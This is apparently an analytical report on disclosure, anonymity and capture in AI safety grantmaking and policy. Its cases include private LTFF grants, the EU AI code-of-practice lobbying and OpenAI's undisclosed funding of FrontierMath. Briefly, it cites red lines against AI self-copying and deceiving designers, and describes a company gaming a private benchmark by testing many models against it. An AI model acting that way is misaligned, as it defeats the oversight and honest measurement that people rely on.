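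In the longer argument under *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, neither side could prove much. Linch, speaking for himself, said that people who weren't comfortable trusting the managers' judgment probably shouldn't donate, and suggested other places to give. A critic answered that he would happily trust their judgment if he could see what they had decided, but for all he knew, they were paying charities run by their friends. Another wrote that "Don't you trust me?" is "the question of the conman". This hurt one of the fund's staff, who had tried to write a defence but realised he couldn't clear himself without sophisticated audits and information he didn't have. The critic replied that he didn't for a moment think the staff member was a con artist, but that he had no way of checking.

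The FTX fraud is a weaker argument for publishing grants than the critics supposed, because it took place inside the exchange and a list of every grant in effective altruism wouldn't have revealed it. But it did damage the argument that donors could rely on people the movement regarded as trustworthy, and the managers had little other reassurance to give donors who couldn't see the private grants.

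The private grants still had some outside checks. According to calebp, the charity's trustees oversaw the larger ones. A critic pointed out that the charity's annual report listed organisations that had received at least £25,000, but not individuals. An organisation with a large grant could avoid a write-up but might still be named in the annual report.

Letting donors restrict their gifts to public grants would probably have changed very little. If a tenth of a fund's spending goes to private grants, the fund can honor restrictions on up to 90% of its money by assigning that money to public grants and paying for the private ones with the rest. But if 80% of the money were restricted, half of every remaining dollar would go to private grants. The donors who gave that money would notice, and some might then leave or restrict their gifts too.

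The collapse also made publicity riskier for grantees. In 2023, one of the fund's managers wrote about a grantee who was advising on American financial regulation. The manager thought a connection to effective altruism had probably gone from a mild advantage to a moderate liability within a year, while the grantee thought it still helped. An applicant deciding whether to accept a public page can't know how an employer will view the funder five years later, and anyone who copied the page will still have it.

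### Counting the private grants

The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In that period, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on them. If the totals include these grantees, they made up 16% of grantees and received 11.6% of the money, and their grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $39,000 for everyone else. If the totals exclude them, they received 10.4% of the money.

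The fund also listed about 70 grants, worth roughly $2 million, with "Anonymous" in place of the recipient's name. These appear to be in addition to the 52. Many of the descriptions fit Bergal's explanation. One person needed $14,488 to study AI safety before joining the British civil service, and another needed $12,000 to live on while waiting to start at an American think tank. The largest anonymous grant, $250,000 for a conference, is harder to explain by a personal worry. About 70% of the anonymous grants were for $30,000 or less, but these made up only about a quarter of the anonymous money. A fund that promised anonymity only for small grants could therefore protect most of the people who want privacy and still name the recipients of most of the money.

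These figures don't show how many people publication had deterred before November 2021, because the fund had no record of people who never applied. The 52 may include some of them, but they also include people who would have accepted a public report if the fund had insisted and who chose the private option because it had almost no downside for them. Under the old rule, the fund could have lost anywhere from none to all of the 52 grantees over those 16 months, depending on how many would have stayed away. The count also leaves out people who didn't apply because they hadn't heard about the new rule or didn't believe the fund could keep a secret.

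Comparing the years before and after the change doesn't help much either. In the second half of 2021, which fell mostly before the announcement, only two of the fund's 34 grantees asked for no public report. Applications then rose from about 35 a month to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* mentions 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. But effective altruism had much more money for most of 2022, and public interest in AI was rising quickly by the end of that year, so the fund would probably have grown under the old rule too.

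It could have learned more by asking every successful applicant, after the decision, whether they would have applied if the report had been compulsory. Some would exaggerate, but the answers would still distinguish people who needed privacy from those who only preferred it.

That distinction later bothered Linch Zhang, the fund manager who posts as Linch. In the next report, *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) counted 25 grantees who asked for anonymity and received $790,251 in total, and 13 who asked for no report at all and received $529,819. Together they were 27% of the fund's 141 grantees and received about a quarter of its $5.36 million. Zhang wrote that he had become slightly more doubtful about anonymous grants. He suspected that some people asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying. He found this understandable in each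 case but thought it left everyone else less well informed. At least one other manager disagreed.

To give donors some idea of what these grants were for, Zhang described one. The fund had given $17,000 to someone studying the security of new biotechnology, and he thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year. His main doubt was that he had relied on advisers more than he would have liked. Both he and the grantee wanted to keep some details private, but his description still gave more information than the database did for many named grantees.

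### Evaluators who keep their names back

Publishing names and reasons can also harm the people who choose grants. An evaluator who rejects 80 proposals in a small field will meet some of the applicants at the next conference, and may one day need a job from one of them.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a round of its S-Process for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of the twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. The other three chose to stay anonymous. Two of them sat on the six-person main panel, and the third sat on a three-person panel meant to favour projects promoting freedom.

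The round recommended $34.33 million in grants. If all the evaluators on a panel had equal influence, the three anonymous ones would have steered about $10.5 million of it. This is only a rough estimate, because their actual influence depended on how far Tallinn chose to rely on each of them. A fund that required names might have had to replace all three, or they might have served reluctantly. As with the 52 grantees, the number who chose anonymity is an upper limit on how many of the people who served would have been lost. It doesn't count anyone who declined because even anonymous service seemed too risky.

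The fund publishes how much each panel recommended for each organisation without saying who held which opinion. One asterisk marks a grant that one evaluator wanted to disown publicly, and two asterisks mean that at least two did. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, has two asterisks beside its recommended $667,000. Readers learn that the panel disagreed sharply about the company, and the evaluators who objected avoid an awkward conversation with its founders.

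This anonymity depends partly on courtesy. Evaluators may publish their own scores if they hide the names of colleagues who asked for privacy. If both named members of the freedom panel did this, a determined reader could work out much of what the third had recommended, and might then guess who it was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts this risk and asks people not to unmask anyone deliberately, because that would disrespect people who served on the understanding that they would stay anonymous.

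### Closed meetings that publish a joint statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety publish the names of people who agree with a conclusion but keep the argument behind it private. They bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The first four meetings were near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September, and in Shanghai in July 2025. After each meeting, participants issued a short statement with a list of signatories.

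The Beijing statement proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, helping people make weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving its designers. Readers can see who signed, but they can't find out who wanted a stricter list, who objected to which line, or what evidence changed anyone's mind.

The organisers might want the discussion closed because participants could get into trouble if their remarks were published. A Chinese professor could probably sign a general warning about self-copying AI safely. It would be much riskier for him to have a transcript online in which he told a room of foreigners that a leading Chinese company was careless. An American who described the weaknesses of her own government's policy would face a similar but smaller risk. Closing the discussion brings in people who can safely be seen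 at the meeting but would be at risk if strangers could quote them.

People who can't risk being seen at the meeting, such as a company employee whose managers dislike public statements or an official with a security clearance, would need the guest list kept private as well. An attendee could decline to sign, but readers then couldn't tell whether that person had rejected the conclusions or never attended.

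A statement that everybody signs is also likely to contain only what the most cautious signatory could accept. It might record a real agreement between experts who persuaded one another over two days of argument, or it might be what remained after each side removed the parts it couldn't defend at home. Nobody has run an open version of these meetings with the same guest list, so there is no direct evidence of who would have stayed away. The organisers could publish the main disagreements without names, and ask the people who turned down an invitation whether more or less privacy would have changed their answer.

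### What happened when journals named their reviewers

Scientific journals have tested publishing reasons and names with peer reviewers, whose work resembles that of grant evaluators. Reviewers judge papers submitted by people they may know, and they are usually unpaid and anonymous.

Susan van Rooyen, Fiona Godlee and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and published it in 1999 as *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*. The journal sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and asked one of them, chosen at random, to reveal their name to the authors. The reviews themselves stayed private. Editors and authors then scored each review from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from.

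By 2010, *BMJ* reviewers routinely signed the reviews that authors saw. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, van Rooyen, Tony Delamothe and Stephen Evans told about half of the reviewers, chosen at random, that their signed report might also appear online beside the published paper. These reviewers learned this after agreeing to review but before starting.

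Giangiacomo Bravo, Francisco Grimaldo and colleagues (2019) studied a case closer to an unsigned public rationale. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* examines an Elsevier trial in which journals put reviewers' reports online but let each reviewer decide whether to be named. The data covered 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017.

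| | What changed | Willingness to review | Quality and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1999 | Authors learned the reviewer's name | 35% declined, compared with 23% of anonymous reviewers | Average score 3.09, compared with 3.06; no clear change in time |
| *BMJ*, 2010 | Signed reviews could go online | 55% declined, with no comparison group | No clear change in quality; reviews took 25 minutes longer |
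| Bravo and colleagues, 2019 | Reports went online; names were optional | No clear change, after allowing for a downward trend | No clear change in recommendations or turnaround time |

The 1999 trial gives the best estimate of how naming reviewers affects participation, because the journal chose at random which reviewers to ask to be named. Refusals rose by 12 percentage points, although the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 24 points. An editor who needs two reviews would have to invite about 3.1 people on average instead of 2.6. A large medical journal can easily do that, but a fund that knows only five people able to judge a proposal, two of whom work with the applicant, may run out of people to ask.

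The 55% figure from 2010 is much less informative. Busy reviewers often decline ordinary invitations, and the journal told reviewers which group they were in only after they had agreed. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of the 568 people who declined were worried about publication.

The 2010 trial is better evidence on review quality than the 1999 one. In 1999 the named reviewers who remained did about as well as the anonymous ones, but the best reviewers might have refused to be named while the others tried harder, and the two effects could have cancelled out. In 2010 the reviews in both groups were again about equally good, and different refusals can't explain that because all the reviewers had already agreed to take part. Those told that their reviews might be published spent longer on them, perhaps because they chose their words more carefully.

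Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues reported in *Open peer review: a randomised controlled trial* (2000) that 76% of reviewers for the *British Journal of Psychiatry* agreed to sign their reviews. Among those who agreed, reviewers randomly assigned to sign wrote better and more courteous reviews, took longer, and were more likely to recommend publication. The 1999 trial found no clear change in recommendations, but the possibility still matters for funds considering whether to name their grant evaluators, because slightly kinder evaluations may lead a fund to pay for weaker projects.

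Bravo and colleagues found that publishing the content of reviews hardly affected who took part, at least while reviewers could remain anonymous. Only 8.1% chose to be named. Reviewers accepted fewer invitations during the scheme, but the researchers attributed this to a decline that had already begun. The journals hadn't chosen reviewers or papers at random, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide. They also published reports only for accepted papers, so objections that contributed to a rejection never appeared online. A fund that published its reasons for rejecting people would be asking more of its evaluators.

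The studies suggest that disclosing reviewers' names deters them more than publishing what they wrote. Even disclosing names only to the authors seems to have deterred some reviewers, probably because the authors were the people most likely to resent the review. A fund could therefore publish its reasons unsigned and expect to keep most of its evaluators. This would work less well where readers could recognise the source without a name, as with the team leader's former supervisor.

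Applicants are harder to keep anonymous than evaluators. A fund can explain why it liked a project without naming the evaluator, but a description of the project may identify the applicant even if the fund removes the name. DevonFritz's totals by type of grant would protect applicants better than a detailed anonymous write-up, but readers could learn almost nothing from them about whether any particular grant was sensible.

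### Who openness brings in

Publication also tends to attract people who can't get the same information privately. An applicant in Berkeley can ask a former grantee over lunch what the fund is looking for. An equally good applicant in Nairobi who knows nobody in the field has to work it out from what the fund publishes. If the fund explains that the committee doubted a team could hire fast enough, she can learn to put a hiring plan in her proposal, which she couldn't learn from a list of winners.

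The Elsevier scheme offers a little evidence for this. During the scheme, younger reviewers and those outside universities were more willing to accept invitations, and their reports were more positive and more objective. Few of them can have wanted public credit, since so few reviewers signed their reports. They may have liked the idea of open review more than older professors did. If so, the same might be true of younger researchers whom a fund asks for advice.

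Small donors are in much the same position as the applicant in Nairobi. Someone who gives a fund $200 has only its website to go on, while a $2 million donor can ask the managers to explain their decisions in person. When the Long-Term Future Fund published its long report in 2023, one reader whose organisation treats patients in rural Uganda thanked the managers for it. He said the write-ups made him more comfortable with what was going on in a part of the movement that could look like a black box. He still found it hard to accept $100,000 for one person's six months of AI safety research when his organisation could treat more than 50,000 people with that money.

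Such donors may not bring in much money. According to calebp, a fairly small share of donors supplied most of EA Funds' budget. Small donors matter more for the Long-Term Future Fund's independence than for its budget. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and the fund was trying to rely on it less. If the fund lost small donors by keeping more grants private, it would depend more on the few large donors who could ask their questions directly.

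Secrecy can also increase the number of participants, but that is not an improvement if some of them would leave on learning the facts. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, a test of AI systems, later said they might have refused if they had known that OpenAI was paying for it.

Outside critics depend on published reasons too, but they have something to lose by speaking up. A researcher who expects to apply to the same fund again may keep quiet about a grant she thinks was foolish, especially if she has to sign her criticism. After FTX's collapse, someone posting as "some person" asked EA Funds whether it had changed its mind about trust. A funder that wants to hear from people who depend on its money will probably have to let them withhold their names, as EA Funds did for its grantees.

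## Whether publicity prevents capture or makes it easier

An anonymous critic can accuse a fund of favouring its friends, but to prove it she has to know who the friends are and why the fund paid them. The usual argument for publicity as a check on capture is that it lets outsiders compare the fund's relationships with its reasons. Suppose the committee member who wants to fund his housemate's team says that its early results are strong. If the fund publishes both this reason and the fact that his housemate works there, readers can look up the results and check whether he required equally strong results from strangers. Readers who saw only the reason would have no cause to doubt him, and those who knew only about the housemate could suspect him but couldn't tell whether the team deserved the money.

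He may expect this and leave the team alone. Suppose the gratitude and quiet home he would get from the grant are worth $5,000 to him, and getting caught would cost him $50,000 in lost work. He will hold back if he thinks the chance of getting caught is above one in ten. Publication raises that chance only if somebody reads what the fund publishes. Even then, the threat of getting caught deters only people with something to lose.

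Published records can also help whoever is trying to capture a committee, most clearly when they show how each member voted.

### Buying a committee for almost nothing

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that an outsider who can see every vote may be able to buy a committee's decision very cheaply. Suppose five members vote on a measure that they all dislike. It needs three votes to pass, and each member loses 10 if it does. A lobby approaches each of them privately and offers 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, meaning that the measure would have failed without it. For any other yes vote it offers a token 0.01. One member's choices then look like this:

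| How many of the other four vote yes | He votes no | He votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 (measure fails) | +0.01 (measure fails) |
| Two | 0 (measure fails) | +1 (measure passes: 11 minus 10) |
| Three or four | −10 (measure passes) | −9.99 (measure passes) |

Each member does slightly better by voting yes, whatever the others do. All five have the same offer, so they all vote yes and the measure passes. It would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so nobody's vote was decisive and the lobby doesn't have to pay anyone 11. The lobby spends 0.05 in total, and the members together lose 50.

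A single official with the same preferences would have demanded more than 10, so in this case five people are cheaper to corrupt than one. Dal Bó (2004), in the working-paper version of the article, found that the scheme works on committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. If the measure needed all five votes, every yes vote would be decisive and the lobby would owe 55. Talking beforehand doesn't help the members, because someone who promises to vote no still gains by voting yes. The scheme does require members to believe that the lobby would pay for a decisive vote, which is easier if it has dealt with many committees and kept its word.

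The lobby can make this offer only if it can find out who voted yes. Under a secret ballot it can pay only according to the result, so it has to make three members want the measure to pass. That takes just over 10 each, or about 30 in total. Publishing only the count falls in between. An outsider could tie bribes to the count, but according to Dal Bó such schemes are complicated and work only if the voters know what everyone else has been offered.

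The lobby may not need such a clever offer, however. *Buying voters* (2024) analyses a three-member committee whose members dislike a measure to different degrees, and a briber who pays a flat price for each yes vote. Even a small bribe can win over all three, because a member who expects the others to take the money doesn't expect his own vote to matter and may as well take it too. This is only one possible outcome, since members who expect their colleagues to resist have more reason to resist themselves.

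A secret ballot also has a drawback, because people who want to hold members to account cannot see who voted the wrong way. Dal Bó adds accountability to the model as a personal penalty, such as losing a seat, for anyone seen to vote for a bad measure. He assumes that under a secret ballot the public would replace the whole committee after a bad decision. The table gives the least the lobby must spend to be sure of winning. The last column is not in his paper, but it follows from the same reasoning if nobody can replace the members.

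| Personal penalty | Named votes | Secret votes, everyone replaced | Secret votes, nobody replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost nothing | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 | 90 | 90 | 30 |

When the public can replace the committee, secrecy makes bribery more expensive until the penalty reaches 15. Beyond that, the cost is the same either way, but named votes let the public remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones. But many bodies in AI safety belong in the last column. Donors can leave a fund but can't vote its managers out, and some boards choose their own successors. For these bodies, named votes make bribery more expensive once each member stands to lose more than 6 by being seen to vote the wrong way.

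All this assumes that the public can recognise a bad vote. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure on individual members is both strong and "well advised". If a board member votes to delay a dangerous model, the strongest pressure on her may come from customers and investors who wanted it released, and publishing her vote would then help them.

Nobody has documented a scheme like this at an AI safety organisation. If an AI company did reward a helpful adviser, it would probably use a job, research access or an invitation to the next panel rather than cash. Public votes would let a panel member who hopes to work at the company prove that she voted its way. With secret votes, she could only say so, and a colleague who voted against the company could say the same.

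### Drafting the European code of practice

An AI company that wants softer rules can usually get a meeting with the people writing them, so it seldom needs to buy votes. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added these models late in the negotiations and left the provisions fairly vague. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was supposed to fill in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission says companies that sign will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Changing a few words of the code can therefore be worth a lot to them.

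The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on September 30, 2024. The experts issued drafts in November, December and March, asked for written comments on each, and finished on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline.

The AI Office also invited the companies that make the models to separate workshops with the experts. The European Commission justified this by saying that the companies were the code's main addressees. That is a fair reason to talk to them, since they know things about their models that outsiders can't. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Commission promised to send high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary.

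In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving these companies privileged access. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported workshop list. About 350 other organisations took part mainly through crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked. They could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. Sources said they never received the promised minutes. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

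Some participants couldn't find out who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and didn't get one. She wrote down every name she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to see who might be an ally. Her organisation repeated its complaints publicly that month in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

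Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. It was right about the numbers, since the workshop list must have had just over 30 names and the Commission had approved almost 400 organisations. But an hour with the drafters gives a participant more influence than one vote among hundreds on which question to ask. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society.

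A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the workshops. He may have meant that everyone could use the surveys and working groups, which is true, but the companies also had channels of their own.

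### What changed between the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second draft with the third and found several changes that companies had asked for:

- The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that companies must check for. The third moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration".
- Companies had to carry out copyright checks on datasets they got from others. In the third draft they had to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information.
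- A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue for the first change. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission with "grave concern" about the draft, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

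This is good evidence that the companies coordinated and got what they wanted on these points, but weaker evidence that they got it because of the workshops. The experts might have decided on their own that discrimination did not fit well in a list of dangers from unusually powerful models, or softened the text because a code that nobody signed would achieve little. The campaigners were also looking for concessions to industry, so a count of every change in the third draft might look less one-sided.

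The experts' reasons for each change would have helped outsiders choose between these explanations. In the introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs thanked participants for feedback that had led to "substantial changes" and invited more on every part of the text through the survey, the provider workshops and the working groups. But nobody could tell from this whose feedback had moved discrimination down the list, or what the argument was. A table of the main requests on each clause, who made them, and why the experts accepted or rejected them would have been very useful.

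A researcher, Mateus Carvalho, later tried to reconstruct some of this by asking the Commission in December 2025 for participant lists, meeting records and the comments people had submitted. His correspondence, posted on AsktheEU, a website for such requests, mentions about 1,000 feedback forms on the three drafts, 427 submissions to an earlier consultation, and minutes of five workshops. In February 2026 the Commission asked him to cut his request to 15 documents, about 1% of the total. It later sent him several replies with attachments, but by then the code had been final for months and he could no longer use them to influence it.

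The published drafts helped the companies too. The second draft divided risks into a compulsory list and a weaker one, so lobbyists could ask the experts to move discrimination to the weaker list, a more precise and modest-sounding request than asking them to ignore it. Participants also had little time to read the drafts. One person at a non-profit told the campaigners that the big companies had more policy staff than all the civil society groups put together. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that even people who praised the process as inclusive thought its speed and technical difficulty kept some participants out. *Regulating AI Agents* describes much the same problem at the European committee that writes technical standards under the AI Act. Anyone may formally join the committee, but its members come largely from industry.

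The Commission had also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to help. Wavestone had won an award from Microsoft as a business partner, Intellera belonged to a company that works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all the big technology firms were paying members of the think tank. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but he wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. According to insiders, the consultants' work went beyond logistics and included reviewing or summarising written comments for the drafters. In June, the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Euronews, 2025).

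Some of the pressure was public. Meta's top lobbyist said that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and in July it rejected the finished code anyway. The American government wrote to the Commission to object to the draft. Publishing a record of contacts does little against a company willing to make its threat in public, because the threat depends on the company's power to refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American firms privileged access while the experts were completing the text. Other participants could see least of this stage, since they had sent their last comments in March.

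Once the code was public, outsiders could at least check it against the law. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The complaint was that the code exempted companies from some of the record-keeping on energy use that the AI Act requires. The companies that signed the code now belong to a task force, and the Commission publishes its rules of procedure and a list of its members. Pfister Fetz couldn't get such a list for the drafting.

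### Who paid for FrontierMath

A company that pays for a test of its own products can influence the test through the terms of the contract, without lobbying anyone. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It kept the problems unpublished so that AI models couldn't learn the answers in training. Epoch had paid dozens of mathematicians to write them. The mathematicians signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them in online editing tools, in case they leaked.

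On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%. On the day of the announcement, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. In January a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support, and that nobody had announced whether OpenAI could see their work.

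It could see most of it. Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the questions and solutions, except that for a set of 50 it gets only the questions.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
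- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.
- Epoch was free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the LessWrong discussion. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and what the funder could see, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But the contract explains only part of the silence. Under its terms, Epoch could have told every mathematician that an AI company was involved, without naming the company, but by Besiroglu's own account it told only some of them.

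Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters told him to get that in writing, although one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept the promise. Another reader asked why this mattered, since OpenAI had plenty of other hard problems to train on. Someone replied that a company can gain a lot from a good test without training on it, by running many small experimental models through it and keeping whatever raises the score. Some contributors had apparently hoped that FrontierMath would give the world early warning of dangerous abilities, and hadn't expected to help a company develop those abilities faster. According to AINews, Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, said that six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered taking part.

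None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the 25% was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen, which it was still preparing. For a month, readers of the o3 announcement had a striking result from an apparently independent test and no way of knowing that OpenAI owned the questions.

The clearest signs of OpenAI's influence are in the contract. Epoch did not disclose its funder for as long as OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI had access to the problems that its competitors didn't. Even a long, honest explanation of how Epoch chose the problems would not have revealed these facts. Epoch could have disclosed them in a single paragraph saying who paid, who owned the questions and who had to approve announcements, which contributors could have read before deciding whether to take part.

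Epoch has since promised to give contributors that information in advance and to announce sponsorship and data access publicly without being asked. It also disclosed that Nat Friedman had funded a pilot and that OpenAI had commissioned a further set of harder problems. When LessWrong readers asked about another benchmark it was developing, a staff member said Epoch intended to be more open with collaborators but didn't think the project was far enough along to need major public disclosures. He guessed that the new test would stay private but wouldn't promise it on Epoch's behalf. These commitments are an improvement, but Epoch still decides when a project is far enough along to need public disclosure.

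Disclosure also doesn't make an organisation less dependent on its funder. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. If no one else would have paid for the problems on better terms, Epoch would have had the same contract even if it had been open about it. The mathematicians would have been better informed, and perhaps fewer of them would have taken part.

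### The Long-Term Future Fund's last $3.7 million

The people who decide on AI safety grants often know each other, have worked together, and fund the same projects. In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it, and their announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, shows these connections. The managers would direct about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the remaining money, to existing applicants and similar projects. Most of that would pass through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the managers. The other $0.9 million would help start the Transformative AI Fund, which would have a different leader but which the announcement's author planned to advise.

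Lightcone Commons uses the same S-Process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its first funders include Jaan Tallinn, who also backs that fund; Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money; and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers expected to continue making grants.

This overlap matters to applicants because a second opinion is useful only if it comes from a different evaluator. Suppose a funder has a 50% chance of overlooking a good project. If four funders judge it independently, the chance that all four overlook it is about 6%, but if they all rely on the same evaluators, it is 50%. The field is less concentrated than it was in 2017, when the fund began, and the announcement gives the arrival of other large grantmaking programmes as one reason for closing. Even so, an applicant whom the fund's managers had underrated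 could easily face the same evaluators at the next place she applied.

The managers recognised that sending the money to a colleague's platform might look bad. Lightcone Commons normally charges 3% for the platform and 2% for its evaluators, and it waived both "to avoid any perception of conflict of interest". If the full $2.8 million went through the platform, the waiver would be worth about $140,000.

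A reader called this a good move but said the conflict had more to do with who would get the grants. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone admitted it.

The reader was right about which problem is larger. If favouritism moved a tenth of the $2.8 million to projects half as good as the alternatives, the loss would equal the waived fee. Even with the fee waived, Habryka still has an interest in his platform's success. Lightcone Commons expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round, so the fund's money could make up 11% to 19% of that total. The platform also received almost all of the fund applications that applicants had agreed to share.

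The managers had a reasonable defence. Donors had given to the fund because they trusted these particular people, so letting them spend what was left was arguably more faithful to the donors than handing everything to a new team. They also didn't pass on the fund's name, because its record mostly reflected their own judgment. The reader was able to object because the announcement disclosed Habryka's two roles, the amounts and the fees. Much of the fund's earlier candour had also led readers to object. But readers who knew about the two roles still couldn't tell whether friendship would affect a particular grant.

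The announcement also revealed an influence that a list of grants would not have shown. The Centre for Effective Altruism housed the fund and bore the legal and reputational risk of unusual grants, such as those to individuals or to work close to politics. The author wrote that over time he had found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around the organisation's needs. He thought its caution was reasonable, but a good, slightly awkward project may have been refused funding over a concern that no assessment of it mentioned. Donors learned about this influence only when the fund was closing.

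Listing every friendship beside every grant would be intrusive, and in a field this small it might not tell readers much, because most grants would have at least one to list. A fund could instead ask evaluators to record how they know each applicant before scoring anything, then publish the success rates for applicants they knew and applicants they didn't. Suppose it accepted 40% of the applicants they knew and 15% of the others. The gap might come from favouritism, or the evaluators might know the better researchers. To find out which, the fund could remove the names from a sample of proposals and pay specialists from outside the evaluators' circle to score them. If the specialists rated the two groups about equally, the evaluators would have been favouring people they knew.

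### Which disclosures help against which kind of capture

Records of contacts are most useful against capture by industry, which exerts its influence largely through meetings and written submissions. They need to be published while the text can still change, together with the drafters' reasons for accepting or refusing each request. Without those reasons, outsiders can see that a company asked for something and got it, but can't tell whether it had a good argument. Declarations of interest also matter, especially for the consultants who decide which comments the drafters read in full.

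The funding terms, including who owns the work, who sees it first and who can delay an announcement, are the most useful disclosure for dealing with capture by a funder. People need to know these terms before they contribute. A log of meetings would add little, since a funder and the organisation it pays will talk anyway.

A log would be even less useful against an inner circle whose members meet socially. Outsiders need to know about personal ties and recusals. They also need the reasons for enough decisions, including refusals, to judge whether friends and strangers were held to the same standard.

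Publishing how each member voted is the riskiest of these disclosures. It is easiest to justify for a board that nobody can replace, if its members care about their reputations and outsiders can recognise a bad vote. A grants committee whose members may later want jobs at AI companies would probably do better to publish its joint reasons and its members' ties to applicants, but keep individual votes private.

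## Whether published reasons constrain later decisions

When a grants committee publishes its joint reasons, outsiders can compare them with its next decision. Suppose the committee gives a research team only one year of funding and explains that it doubts the team can hire fast enough. If it then gives two years of funding to some old friends who have jobs to fill and no candidates, the research team can quote that explanation and ask why hiring no longer matters.

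The committee can still fund its friends, but it now has to justify doing so or accept some embarrassment. Whether that stops it depends on how much it would gain. Suppose that breaking a published safety rule would cost an AI company $50 million in lost staff, customers and goodwill. The company will keep the rule if that means a delay costing $20 million, but break it if the delay would cost $500 million. It is therefore most likely to break the rule when a model is most valuable, which may also be when the model is most dangerous.

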